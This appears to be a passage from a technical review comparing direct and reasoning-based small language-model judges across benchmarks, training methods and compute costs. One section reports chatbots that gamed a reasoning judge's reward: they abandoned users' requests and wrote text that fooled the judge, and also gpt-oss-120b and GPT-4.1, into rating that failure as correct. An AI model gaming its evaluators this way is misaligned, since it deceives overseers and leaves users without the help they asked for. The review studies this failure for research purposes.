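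Xiong and colleagues suggest that the larger models can already follow the criteria without extra reasoning. A lack of room to improve doesn't fully explain the results, because the best judge in the study, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 80.9% on the reasoning tasks, about ten points higher than either large model with thinking off.

Small models can still gain a great deal on hard pairs. Subramanian found gains of 13 to 18 points for Qwen3.5-4B. On simple checks, thinking can hurt even much larger models. Larni and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B on 800 strings, half of them palindromes, with zero, one or four solved examples.

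| Examples in the prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.9% | 95.5% | +3.6 |
| 1 | 89.9% | 81.9% | -8.0 |
| 4 | 95.2% | 88.6% | -6.6 |

Every verdict was readable, so formatting problems can't explain the losses. With four examples, the model recognised 363 of 400 palindromes without thinking and 309 with it. It correctly rejected all but one of the other strings without thinking and all of them with it. Thinking therefore made the model less likely to answer "yes". The published statistics imply that the model judged 55 strings correctly only without thinking and two only with it.

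Larni and colleagues attribute the harm to reasoning interfering with a task the model can already do. That doesn't explain why thinking helped when the prompt contained no examples. The examples may have led the model to reason less carefully, since they showed only questions and short answers. Gemma4-31B performed almost identically with thinking on and off on the four easiest tasks, including palindromes, so thinking doesn't harm every model of about this size. The study ran its two small models, Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-9B, only with thinking off.

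## Models trained to reason before they judge

Thinking modes are trained mostly on mathematics and code, so when thinking fails to improve a verdict, the cause may be too little training on judging. A model trained to reason about judgements might do better.

Several groups have trained small judges to reason before judging since 2025. These usually beat the untrained models by a wide margin, but much of that margin could come from the labels used in training. Their gain over copies trained on the same labels without reasoning ranges from almost nothing to nearly ten points.

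### Example judgements, then rewards

Training usually has two stages. The model first imitates a small set of judgements with reasoning written by a larger model. It then writes its own judgements, and reinforcement learning makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely.

For the first stage, Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Think-J*, used only 707 examples. They started with 10,000 labelled pairs of answers and kept those that the judge got wrong at least once in three attempts. After further filtering for variety and accuracy, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning for the rest. In the second stage, the reward for each judgement was

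r = α · r_accuracy + β · r_format + γ · r_strength

- r_accuracy is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not.
- r_format is 0 if the response follows the required format and −0.5 if it does not.
- r_strength compares the judge's rating of how much better the winner is, from 1 to 3, with a reference rating.

The 7B judge did best with α = β = 1 and γ = 0, so a correct verdict earned one point and a formatting error lost half a point. Without the formatting penalty, the judge's RewardBench score fell from 85.3 to 81.6.

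The usual training algorithm, GRPO, has the model judge each pair several times and compares the rewards within the group. The advantage of judgement i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose a judge makes five attempts at a pair and gets three right. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.49. Each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.82 and each wrong one has −1.22, so training makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. If all five attempts are right, or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair.

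This reward is less informative for a two-way verdict than for a math problem. A bad argument seldom reaches the right number by luck, but it reaches the right one of two verdicts about half the time, and training then reinforces it. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried a stricter rule that rewards the judge only if it is right with the answers in both orders, so lucky guesses are rewarded less often. On 12,700 pairs of answers to questions with checkable solutions, the share that their 8B judge got right in both orders rose from 39.1% to 43.9%. Its accuracy in a single order fell from 59.2% to 58.4%, so the rule made the judge more consistent but not more accurate.

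### Think-J and training on labels alone

Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of preference labels, HelpSteer2 and HH-RLHF, and compared several methods. The table shows overall scores on RewardBench. In the "answer only" method, the model learned to write the verdict with no reasoning. The classifier gives each answer a numerical score without writing any text.

| Model and labels | Untrained, direct | Answer only | Classifier | Imitated reasoning | Think-J |
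|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | 68.8 | 54.6 | 83.9 | 74.8 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, HH-RLHF | 68.8 | 72.2 | 79.7 | 72.2 | 81.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer2 | 77.4 | 83.5 | 77.3 | 79.8 | 85.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HH-RLHF | 77.4 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 79.7 | 82.0 |

Think-J has the highest score in every row. Its lead of almost 30 points over answer-only training in the first row means little, because the answer-only training probably failed. That model scored between 41 and 48 on three of the four categories, below chance and far below the untrained model. The classifier, trained on the same labels, came within 0.2 points of Think-J.

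Think-J beats the better of the two methods without reasoning by 0.2, 1.4, 1.8 and 3.0 points. Even these margins may be overstated, because the table reports whichever of two kinds of reinforcement learning scored higher. On HelpSteer2, the weaker kind scored 83.2 and 83.3, slightly below the best method without reasoning for each model.

The 79.8 in the imitated reasoning column is unreliable. All five of the paper's scores for Qwen2.5-7B on HelpSteer2 are identical to those it lists elsewhere for a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so one of the two rows was probably copied by mistake.

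Think-J also didn't consistently beat the classifier on RewardBench's Reasoning category, where reasoning before judging would be expected to help most. With Llama and HelpSteer2, the classifier scored 91.8 on Reasoning and Think-J scored 77.8. The classifier may have learned to recognise the style of the correct solutions. Think-J scored higher on Safety, with 90.3 against 81.2. With Qwen, however, Think-J was ahead on Reasoning by 19 points.

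The study's first stage provides its strongest evidence that models have to learn to reason for judging. Prompting the untrained Llama model to reason lowered its score from 68.8 to 58.8. After training on the 707 examples, it reasoned before its verdicts and scored 76.5. The score was substantially lower when the training examples had no reasoning or used reasoning from the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3. Qwen gained less from training, rising from 77.5 with prompted reasoning to 80.0.

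Reasoning may also make a judge less sensitive to bad labels. Huang and colleagues divided HH-RLHF into four groups by label quality and trained a classifier and a Think-J judge on each. The classifier matched or beat Think-J on the two cleaner groups. On the other two, the classifier's accuracy dropped sharply, even below chance, while Think-J's stayed fairly stable. A classifier can learn a reversed preference directly from reversed labels, but this may be harder for a judge that has to give reasons for choosing the worse answer. The study did not test this explanation.

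### JudgeLRM and RM-R1

*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, with no example judgements. The judge scores each answer from 1 to 10. It earns 2 points for putting the answers in the right order and loses 1.5 for the wrong order. It can also earn up to 1.2 points for matching the label's scores and margin, and 1 for correct formatting. If the label is 7 and 4, a correctly formatted judgement of 8 and 4 earns 3.8 points, and one of 4 and 7 loses half a point.

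In Chen, Li and colleagues' *RM-R1* (2025), the judge first decides what kind of question it has. For mathematics, code and similar problems, it solves the problem itself before comparing the answers. For conversation, it writes a rubric and applies it. Training begins with about 8,700 example judgements whose reasoning comes from larger models, followed by reinforcement learning with the reward

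R = +1 if the verdict matches the label, and −1 otherwise.

The RM-R1 judges built on Qwen2.5 scored 85.2 on RewardBench at 7 billion parameters, 88.2 at 14 billion and 91.4 at 32 billion. Only the 32B model, which is well above the small-model range, has a published comparison with answer-only training on the same data. The table shows that comparison and JudgeLRM's. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices subtle errors despite differences in style, and RMB is another preference benchmark.

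| Judge | Test | Answer-only training | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLRM-3B | JudgeLM (F1) | 75.05 | 84.61 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | JudgeLM (F1) | 83.06 | 84.73 |
| JudgeLRM-3B | PandaLM (F1) | 66.10 | 72.12 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | PandaLM (F1) | 67.98 | 75.05 |
| RM-R1, 32B | RewardBench | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| RM-R1, 32B | RM-Bench | 75.4 | 79.1 |
| RM-R1, 32B | RMB | 65.9 | 73.0 |

How much reasoning helped RM-R1 depended on the benchmark. Reasoning added half a point on RewardBench, where the answer-only model already scored above 90, and seven points on RMB.

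JudgeLRM's gains are harder to interpret because its tests allow ties, so they are not binary. On JudgeLM, whose labels come from GPT-4, reasoning raised the 3B model's F1 by 9.6 points but its agreement with the labels only from 83.6% to 83.7%. The number of errors hardly changed, so the F1 gain mostly reflects which kinds of error the model made. The results on PandaLM, which has human labels, are more convincing because agreement also rose, by 7.1 points at 3B and 4.7 at 7B. With ties removed, JudgeLRM-7B reached an F1 of 83.5 on PandaLM, compared with 74.5 for the untrained model. The paper doesn't report this figure for the answer-only model, which would be the most important comparison for two-way verdicts.

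The JudgeLRM paper also examines whether the gain depends on how much reasoning a verdict needs. It divides PandaLM into five categories and compares the 7B judge with its answer-only counterpart.

| Category | Items rated as needing reasoning | Gain in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and media | 28.7% | +4.5 |
| Everyday utilities | 24.2% | +4.3 |
| Search | 18.5% | +2.3 |
| Social and professional networks | 11.5% | +1.7 |
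| Office software | 6.7% | 0.0 |

The neat pattern supports choosing by task, but it rests on only five points, each from 100 to 200 items. The ratings are also questionable. One published example asks which of two answers, x = 2 or x = 0, solves x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0. The rater scored the item as easy, giving it 3 out of 10 for the reasoning needed, and explained that x = 2 is correct. But substituting 2 gives −20, and the only real solution is 4.

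Strong performance on one judging test also may not carry over to others. JudgeLRM-7B slightly outperformed DeepSeek-R1 on PandaLM, with an F1 of 75.1 against 72.5. On RewardBench, RM-R1 reports a score of 75.2 for a JudgeLRM model. Qwen2.5-7B, without training as a judge, scored 77.4 in the Think-J study, though the prompts differed.

### Reasoning learned on other tasks

J1 directly compares general reasoning training with training on judgements. Whitehouse and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 22,000 synthetic pairs, giving it a reward of 1 for each correct verdict. They compared it with DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, which had learned to reason from 800,000 of DeepSeek-R1's responses.

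| 8B model | RewardBench | JudgeBench, right in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 69.5 | 32.3 |
| Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 73.7 | 30.5 |
| J1 | 85.7 | 42.0 |

General reasoning training, used for the distilled model, added 4.2 points on RewardBench and none on JudgeBench. Training on judgements, used for J1, added 16.2 and 9.7 points respectively. But J1's training also included labels that the distilled model's did not, and the study has no model trained on those labels to give only an answer. J1's larger gains may therefore come partly from the labels rather than from learning to reason before judging.

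The breakdown by category suggests that the labels account for much of the improvement. J1 gained 34 points on Chat Hard, 21 on Safety and 9 on Reasoning, whereas turning on Qwen3's thinking mode had helped most on Reasoning and little on Safety. J1's training data also resembles part of the test. A model wrote the worse answer in 17,000 of the training pairs by altering the user's request and answering the altered version. In many Chat Hard pairs, the worse answer also responds to an altered request.

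Small differences between versions of J1 may be due to chance. Changing the reward for a wrong verdict from 0 to −1 should have almost no effect in standard GRPO, because the advantages stay the same. Yet the score on FollowBenchEval, a test of 205 pairs, fell from 48.3 to 42.0 after this change, while the score on JudgeBench rose by 2.9 points.

RM-R1 is another test of transfer, because its developers also started from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. At 7 billion parameters, the judge built on a distilled model scored 80.1 on RewardBench and 55.1 on RMB, while the one built on ordinary Qwen2.5 scored 85.2 and 66.4. The distilled version led only on RM-Bench, by about two points. DeepSeek built its 7B model on a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, which may have weakened it on conversation. At 14 billion parameters, the two judges scored within a point of each other on RewardBench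 and RMB, and the distilled version led by 5.4 points on RM-Bench.

Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning are a closer pair, since the second is a further-trained version of the first. *SLMJury* tested both on right-or-wrong verdicts and on scoring summaries and conversations from 1 to 5. The last two columns give rank correlations with the scores of human experts and of two much larger models.

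| Judge | Right-or-wrong verdicts | Summaries, against people | Conversations, against large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 89.6% | 0.520 | 0.215 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 88.2% | 0.479 | 0.570 |

Phi-4 does slightly better than Phi-4-Reasoning on verdicts and on agreement with people, while Phi-4-Reasoning agrees far more closely with the large models. *SLMJury* concludes that reasoning helps with overall quality but adds noise to a binary decision. However, the models also differ in other ways. Phi-4-Reasoning had additional training, and for the verdicts it had the longer token limit and sampled with some randomness, while Phi-4 gave quick verdicts and always took the likeliest token.

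Phi-4 prompted to reason, which had the same token limit, is a fairer comparison for the verdicts. It scored 87.2%, and Phi-4-Reasoning scored a point higher, so the training seems to have made the model's reasoning slightly better for judging, though still not worth using when a reference answer is available. The training made the 3.8B version a worse judge, with Phi-4-mini-Reasoning scoring 83.3% compared with 87.6% for Phi-4-mini prompted to reason. Unreadable verdicts account for only about a third of that gap.

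On conversations, the correlation measures how closely a judge agrees with two large models. A model trained on long reasoning may score well partly because it shares their preferences, without being a better judge of quality. Of these tests, only the summaries have human scores, and the results there show no sign that reasoning training helped.

### Judges that train other models

Developers can also use a judge's scores as the reward when they train a chatbot on tasks with no checkable answer. Small errors in the judge's scores then matter more, because training favours any response that scores highly, even if it doesn't deserve to.

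In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3 judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce the verdicts of gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model, treating those verdicts as ground truth. They trained the direct judges only on the verdicts. They first trained the reasoning judges, which had up to 8 billion parameters, to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, then rewarded them for matching its verdicts.

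For Qwen3-8B choosing between two answers, this is also one of the best comparisons on the same labels.

| Qwen3-8B | Direct | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79.8% | 85.0% |
| After training | 90.0% | 94.8% |

Labels helped more than reasoning, but reasoning still removed about half of the remaining errors. Part of reasoning's advantage may come from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning text, which the direct judge did not receive. When the judges scored single responses from 0 to 9, training made the gap between the reasoning and direct judges much smaller.

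Liu and colleagues then used the judges that score single responses to train three chatbots of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Chatbots trained with direct judges soon earned nearly full marks from those judges, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b collapsed. Larger direct judges only delayed this. When the chatbots were trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, their scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly at first and then steeply after 700 to 1,000 training steps.

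The high scores were undeserved. The researchers read more than 100 responses from a Llama-3.1-8B chatbot trained under the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had stopped doing what users asked. Instead, it wrote text that misled the judge into treating its failure to help as correct. The same approach worked on gpt-oss-120b, even after the researchers rewrote the prompt to warn against it, and on GPT-4.1, which chose this chatbot's creative writing over that of a much stronger model about 90% of the time.

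The reasoning judges had therefore learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b closely enough to share its weaknesses. Two further results support this reading. Reasoning judges trained on rewards alone, without gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, failed in the same way as direct ones. A direct 14B judge that received rubrics from gpt-oss-120b also failed, although its agreement score on ordinary responses (89.7) was slightly higher than the 8B reasoning judge's (89.3). Agreement on a fixed test therefore doesn't show how well a judge will perform when another model is trained to earn high scores from it.

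### Learning from reasoning without writing it

A model might benefit from training on reasoning text even if it later answers directly. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this for ranking search results in *TFRank*. They trained models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on relevance labels, finer grades from 0 to 4 and explanations written by DeepSeek-R1. Some training examples had reasoning before the answer and others had an empty thinking passage, so the models learned to answer with or without reasoning. In use, the model writes only a yes-or-no verdict and a grade. Its ranking score is the average of the probability of "yes" and the expected grade, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

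The table gives NDCG@10 on BRIGHT for the version built on Qwen3-0.6B.

| Training | Mode in use | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|
| None | direct | 7.7 |
| Full | direct | 18.3 |
| Full | thinking | 9.5 |
| Without reasoning text | direct | 16.3 |

The fully trained model ranked almost twice as well without reasoning first. Reasoning made its scores cluster at the extremes, a problem other reasoning rerankers share.

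Training on reasoning text accounted for only two of the 10.6 points of improvement. About 40% of that gain came from one of BRIGHT's twelve sets, which covers a little-used programming language and where the score rose from 6.2 to 15.9. On three of the other sets, the model did better without training on reasoning text. Fan and colleagues report a single run of each version, so the true benefit could be smaller than two points.

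Na found that training guard models on labels alone matched training them with reasoning, which gives little reason to expect a larger effect on two-way verdicts. Pairwise judging might be different, because comparing two answers takes more work than recognising a threat. Researchers could test this by training one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on Think-J's 707 examples with reasoning and another on the labels alone, mixing direct examples into both training sets, and having both models answer directly.

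## What thinking costs and when it is worth paying for

Estimates of the resources thinking uses vary even more than estimates of its benefits. Jayarao and colleagues estimate that a thinking judge uses less than twice the resources of a direct one, while *SLMJury* reports a nearly 800-fold saving from skipping the reasoning. The two figures measure different things, so both could be true of the same judge.

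### Operations, output limits and delay

Jayarao and colleagues estimate the arithmetic operations a judge performs, including those needed to read the prompt. For a prompt of L tokens and an output of T tokens, the main term in their estimate is

operations ≈ N · (4 + 2r) · d² · (L + T)

where N is the number of layers in the model, d is their width and r describes the size of one component within each layer. A token therefore costs about the same whether the model reads it or writes it. Prompts that contain two full answers are long, so reading them dominates the total. For Qwen3-4B, thinking multiplied the operations spent on output by 3.6 to 7.3, but the total only by 1.5 on Chat and Safety, 1.9 on Chat Hard and 2.5 on Reasoning.

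The direct judge in that study also wrote some explanation, which raised the baseline compute. Thinking takes about 1.7 to 3.2 times as much compute as a one-word verdict, based on the same figures. These figures can't be used to compare models of different sizes, because the estimate for reading the prompt is the same for the 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B models, even though a larger model needs several times as much compute per token.

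*SLMJury* uses the price formula αB_in + βB, where B_in is the length of the prompt, B is the limit on output, and α and β are the prices of an input and an output token. If output tokens are so expensive that the price of the prompt is negligible, raising the output limit from 10 to 8,192 tokens multiplies the maximum price by about 819. The actual ratio can be much lower, because judges may stop before the limit and the prompt adds the same amount to the price of both settings. With a 1,000-token prompt and equal token prices, a judge that wrote all 8,192 tokens would cost about nine times as much as one that wrote 10. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, it would cost about 40 times as much.

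Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B and 8B used about six times as many tokens when they thought before judging as when they judged directly, and Qwen3-1.7B used 19 times as many. The ratio also depends on the data. For the 4B model, it was 3.4 on a set of safety prompts and 11.2 on a set of general instructions.

Huang and Wang timed sentiment labelling on a single H100 graphics card. Without examples in the prompt, thinking made Qwen3 models of 4 to 14 billion parameters 2.5 to 4.3 times slower on film reviews, 4.4 to 8.1 times slower on product reviews and 6.5 to 8.0 times slower on emotion classification. Their prompt asked for a brief explanation in both modes, so the slowdown would be larger compared with a non-thinking model that gave only a one-word label.

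### One prompt, three lengths of answer

Suppose a judge reads a 1,000-token prompt. It can write a verdict in 10 tokens, a short explanation and a verdict in 150, or a chain of thought and a verdict in 800. For the prices in the table, we assume that an output token costs as much as five input tokens.

| Measure | Verdict only | Short explanation | Thinking | Thinking vs verdict only | Thinking vs explanation |
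|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | 1,010 | 1,150 | 1,800 | 1.8× | 1.6× |
| Price, in input tokens | 1,050 | 1,750 | 5,000 | 4.8× | 2.9× |
| Decoding steps | 10 | 150 | 800 | 80× | 5.3× |

Decoding steps matter because a model can read a prompt's tokens in parallel but must write its output one token at a time. This one example shows most of the disagreement between the studies. Counting all tokens against a direct judge that explains itself gives a ratio of 1.6, close to the estimate by Jayarao and colleagues. Counting only decoding steps gives 5.3, close to the delays and token ratios in the other two studies.

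In batch scoring, such as grading 100,000 answers overnight, nobody waits for any single verdict and the graphics card works on many items at once, so total computation matters, or price if the operator pays per token. Counting the tokens processed somewhat understates how much thinking slows the batch, because graphics cards usually handle generated tokens less efficiently than prompt tokens, and long outputs occupy memory that other items could use. Timing a batch of real items gives a better estimate than any formula.

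A live filter holds a user's message until the verdict arrives, so the number of decoding steps matters most. At 100 steps per second, a judge that writes only the verdict takes a tenth of a second, while one that thinks first takes eight seconds. More hardware lets the operator screen more messages at once but does little to speed up a single chain of thought.

### Gain per extra token

Guo and colleagues propose a measure that combines gain and cost, which they call marginal efficiency:

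marginal efficiency = (F1_s − F1_0) / (T_s − T_0)

F1_s and T_s are a reasoning method's macro-F1 and total tokens, including prompts, over the whole test set. F1_0 and T_0 are the same figures for direct answering. In the reported results, F1 is a fraction and the ratio is multiplied by 10⁸ to make it readable.

Qwen3-8B gains 0.22 on irony from a chain of thought. The published marginal efficiency of 375 implies that this gain took about 58,800 extra tokens, or 75 for each of the 784 tweets. By the same calculation, the gain per extra token falls quickly for methods that use more tokens.

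| Qwen3-8B on irony | Macro-F1 | Extra tokens per tweet | Marginal efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 44.0 | – | – |
| One chain | 66.1 | 75 | 375 |
| Long chain | 73.0 | 220 | 165 |
| Vote over several chains | 75.1 | 710 | 56 |
| Tree of thought | 78.7 | 2,730 | 16 |

The first 75 tokens added 22 points, while going from a long chain to a tree of thought added fewer than six points and took another 2,500 tokens. Even the first gain may not be worth the tokens, since changing the threshold might achieve much of it without using any more.

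Marginal efficiency has two flaws. The first is that it divides by the tokens for the whole test set, so a larger test lowers the score. On sarcasm, chain-of-thought raised Qwen3-8B's score by 21 points and used 80 extra tokens per tweet, nearly the same ratio of points to tokens as on irony, but the marginal efficiency was only 188 because the sarcasm set has 1,400 tweets. Counting tokens per item avoids this problem. The second flaw is that the sign can mislead. On film-review sentences, a method that votes over short fragments of reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's score by 0.9 points and used fewer tokens than direct answering, which gives a negative value even though the method did better on both counts. Guo and colleagues warn that readers must check the sign of each difference.

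### Thinking only where it changes the verdict

Thinking is wasted when both modes give the same verdict. For Qwen3-4B in the study by Jayarao and colleagues, the two modes were both right or both wrong on 96% of RewardBench's Chat pairs, 91% of Safety, 82% of Reasoning and 74% of Chat Hard. Weighted by the number of pairs, thinking corrected a wrong verdict on about 13% of RewardBench. A perfect router that turned thinking on for exactly those pairs would be right about 94% of the time, compared with 91.5% for always thinking, because it would also avoid the cases where thinking changes a right verdict to a wrong one.

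No real router can identify those pairs in advance, and asking the model doesn't help. When Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3 judges whether they needed to think about a pair, the judges answered yes more than 99% of the time.

Their alternative, RACER (Robust Adaptive Cost-Efficient Routing), trains a small separate network to decide. The network receives numerical summaries of the question and both answers and returns a probability of turning thinking on. Training works as follows:

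1. Run the judge in both modes on about 40,000 labelled pairs. For each mode, record whether the verdict was right (r = 1 or 0) and its token cost c, with direct answering as 1.
2. Let the current router choose a mode for each pair in a batch.
3. Reweight the batch towards bad outcomes. In the accuracy term, pair i gets a weight proportional to exp((r̄ − r_i)/τ), where r̄ is the batch average. In the cost term, it gets exp((c_i − c̄)/τ).
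4. Adjust the router to maximise weighted accuracy minus λ times weighted cost. A small bonus for randomness keeps it from settling on one mode too early.
5. Raise λ, the penalty on cost, if the router exceeds the limit, and lower it if there is room to spare.
6. Repeat, and keep the version with the best accuracy on separate validation data among those within the limit.

The reweighting prepares the router for data unlike its training set. With τ = 1, a pair judged wrongly under the router's choice counts e (about 2.7) times as much as one judged correctly. A smaller τ concentrates training further on the worst cases. In one test, Zhang and colleagues trained the router on safety prompts, where thinking takes little compute, and tested it on pairs where thinking takes more. Reweighting compute use kept it within the limit but lowered accuracy. In the main benchmark tests, they reweighted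 only accuracy.

The table shows accuracy and average tokens used over RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench, with a limit of four times the tokens that direct answering uses. The first router uses the mode that worked on the most similar training pairs. The second and third learn from past results which mode suits each kind of item.

| Router | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
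| RouterBench-KNN | 71.3% at 2.6× | 84.1% at 2.5× | 86.8% at 2.6× |
| RouteLLM-MF | 69.4% at 3.8× | 84.7% at 3.4× | 88.2% at 4.1× |
| M-IRT | 71.6% at 3.4× | 84.3% at 2.7× | 88.9% at 3.4× |
| RACER | 72.2% at 3.6× | 85.8% at 3.4× | 90.0% at 3.9× |

RACER beats the best alternative by 0.6, 1.1 and 1.1 points at 1.7B, 4B and 8B. The comparison at 4B is the cleanest because both methods use the same amount of compute there, while RACER uses more than the runner-up at the other two sizes. The compute limit also restricts the smallest judge most. Qwen3-1.7B uses 19 times as much compute when thinking as when answering directly, so an average limit of 3.6 times lets it think on only about one pair in seven, compared with roughly half for the larger two judges.

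Choosing the right pairs to reason about matters much more than choosing among sophisticated routers. In a test that switched between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a reasoning model of the same size, the RACER router reached 79.4% accuracy at about twice the cost of direct answering. Random routing reached 73.0% at 2.4 times the cost of direct answering, and always reasoning reached 79.9% at 4.1 times.

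These figures leave out the router's own computation. In the benchmark tests, a separate 4-billion-parameter model produced the numerical summaries, which takes about as much computation as having a 4B judge read the prompt a second time. A rule that needs less computation is to turn thinking on only when the direct verdict has a probability near 0.5. The comparison does not include this rule, which is worth trying before RACER.

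### Cheaper help

Rubrics and reference answers closed part of the gap between direct and thinking judges on RewardBench while adding little computation. The table shows each aid's gain in mean accuracy for Qwen3-4B divided by its extra computation, where one unit is the computation a direct verdict takes.

| Help | Total computation (direct = 1) | Points gained per extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | 1.2–1.3 | 18 |
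| Reference answer | 1.2–1.6 | 15 |
| Thinking | 1.5–2.5 | 13 |
| Seven examples | 7.2–9.0 | 0.63 |
| Several verdicts combined | 3.0 | 0.45 |

By this measure, rubrics and references are slightly more efficient than thinking, although thinking produces a larger total gain. Their advantage is larger for live filtering, because they lengthen the prompt but add little to the output. With a rubric, the 4B judge used only 16% to 30% more operations to generate its output.

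The calculation does not include writing the aids. An operator writes a rubric once, but each new question needs its own reference answer, which in this study came from a much stronger model. Producing a reference answer is worthwhile when the judge will grade hundreds of answers to the same question. If every question is new, the operator might as well have the stronger model do the judging.

The figure for examples may be too high. If every prompt starts with the same seven examples, serving software can process them once and reuse the result, which removes most of the extra computation. There is no similar saving for combining verdicts. In *SLMJury*, the best of ten juries of three judges scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for Phi-4 alone.

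Using a slightly larger model is an alternative to thinking. Qwen3-4B needs about 2.4 times as much computation per token as Qwen3-1.7B, while thinking multiplies the smaller model's total computation by about 1.8. On RewardBench, Qwen3-4B without thinking was on average about a point more accurate than Qwen3-1.7B with thinking. The two options are therefore close for batch scoring, but the larger model gives its verdict after far fewer decoding steps.

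Asking for the reason after the answer takes the least compute of any aid. Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, tell the model to state its final answer immediately and then justify it. The software can stop the model once the answer is complete, before it writes the justification. Any benefit must then come from the instruction itself, perhaps because a model told to justify its answer chooses it differently.

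Across 13 models and nine benchmarks, this instruction raised scores in 84.6% of cases, with a mean relative gain of 15.6%. Relative gains can look large when the starting score is low. Llama-3.1-8B more than doubled its score on one set of competition problems, but only from 4.4% to 10.7%. On GSM8K's school math problems, three of the six models with up to 14 billion parameters improved and three got worse. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 11.5% to 13.7% there, but it solved 82.5% in *SLMJury* when told to think step by step, so the instruction clearly does not replace working through the calculation.

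Sin and colleagues tested mathematics, science and knowledge questions, not judging. In the closest study of labelling, by Vamvourellis and Mehta, a label-first prompt lowered GPT-4o's and GPT-4.1's scores on financial sentiment. The instruction adds only a few tokens, so it is worth trying, but an operator should not adopt it untested.

### A test on a few hundred items

Published results come from other people's data, and an operator can check the effect on their own in an afternoon.

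1. Draw about 300 items at random from real traffic and have people label them. Keep a few dozen others for adjusting the prompt.
2. Run the same model on all 300 with thinking off and on. With thinking off, ask for the verdict alone and check that the output contains no reasoning. Add a third run with thinking off and a rubric.
3. Record the verdict, the output tokens and the delay for each item. If the judge compares two answers, run both orders and count a pair as right only if both verdicts are right.
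4. Count the items that were right only with thinking (b) and those that were right only without it (c). The gain is (b − c)/300.
5. Divide b − c by √(b + c). A result above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to be chance.

Suppose thinking corrects 28 of 300 verdicts and makes 12 others wrong. Accuracy rises by 16/300, or 5.3 points. That gain is 16/√40, or 2.5, standard errors, so the improvement is probably real. If thinking corrects 24 and makes 16 wrong, the gain is 2.7 points but only 1.3 standard errors, which is too small to show whether thinking helped.

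The smallest gain the test can detect depends on how often exactly one of the two modes is right. The table gives the approximate true gain that the test would detect in four out of five samples. The examples in the first column are the RewardBench categories where Qwen3-4B had roughly that rate.

| Items where only one mode is right | 300 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (Chat) | 3.6 points | 2.0 points |
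| 10% (Safety) | 5.1 points | 2.8 points |
| 20% (Reasoning) | 7.2 points | 4.0 points |
| 25% (Chat Hard) | 8.1 points | 4.4 points |

Three hundred items are easily enough to detect gains like those on Reasoning and Chat Hard, which were well above ten points. They are probably too few to detect the 3.5-point difference on Safety, and even 1,000 items are too few to reliably detect the changes of a point or so that thinking makes on film reviews. Using the same items for both modes is essential, because with two separate samples of 300 and accuracy around 80%, only a difference of at least about nine points could be detected reliably.

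If the gain is real, the operator can calculate how many extra tokens each additional correct verdict takes. In the first example, 790 extra tokens per item and a gain of 5.3 points come to about 15,000 tokens per additional correct verdict. With a gain of half a point, it would be 158,000. Whether either is worthwhile depends on how serious a wrong verdict is.

This sample is too small to show whether thinking helps under a strict limit on false alarms. An operator who needs such a limit should repeat the comparison on several thousand harmless messages and save the token-probability scores from the runs with and without thinking. The operator could then also try averaging the two sets of scores.
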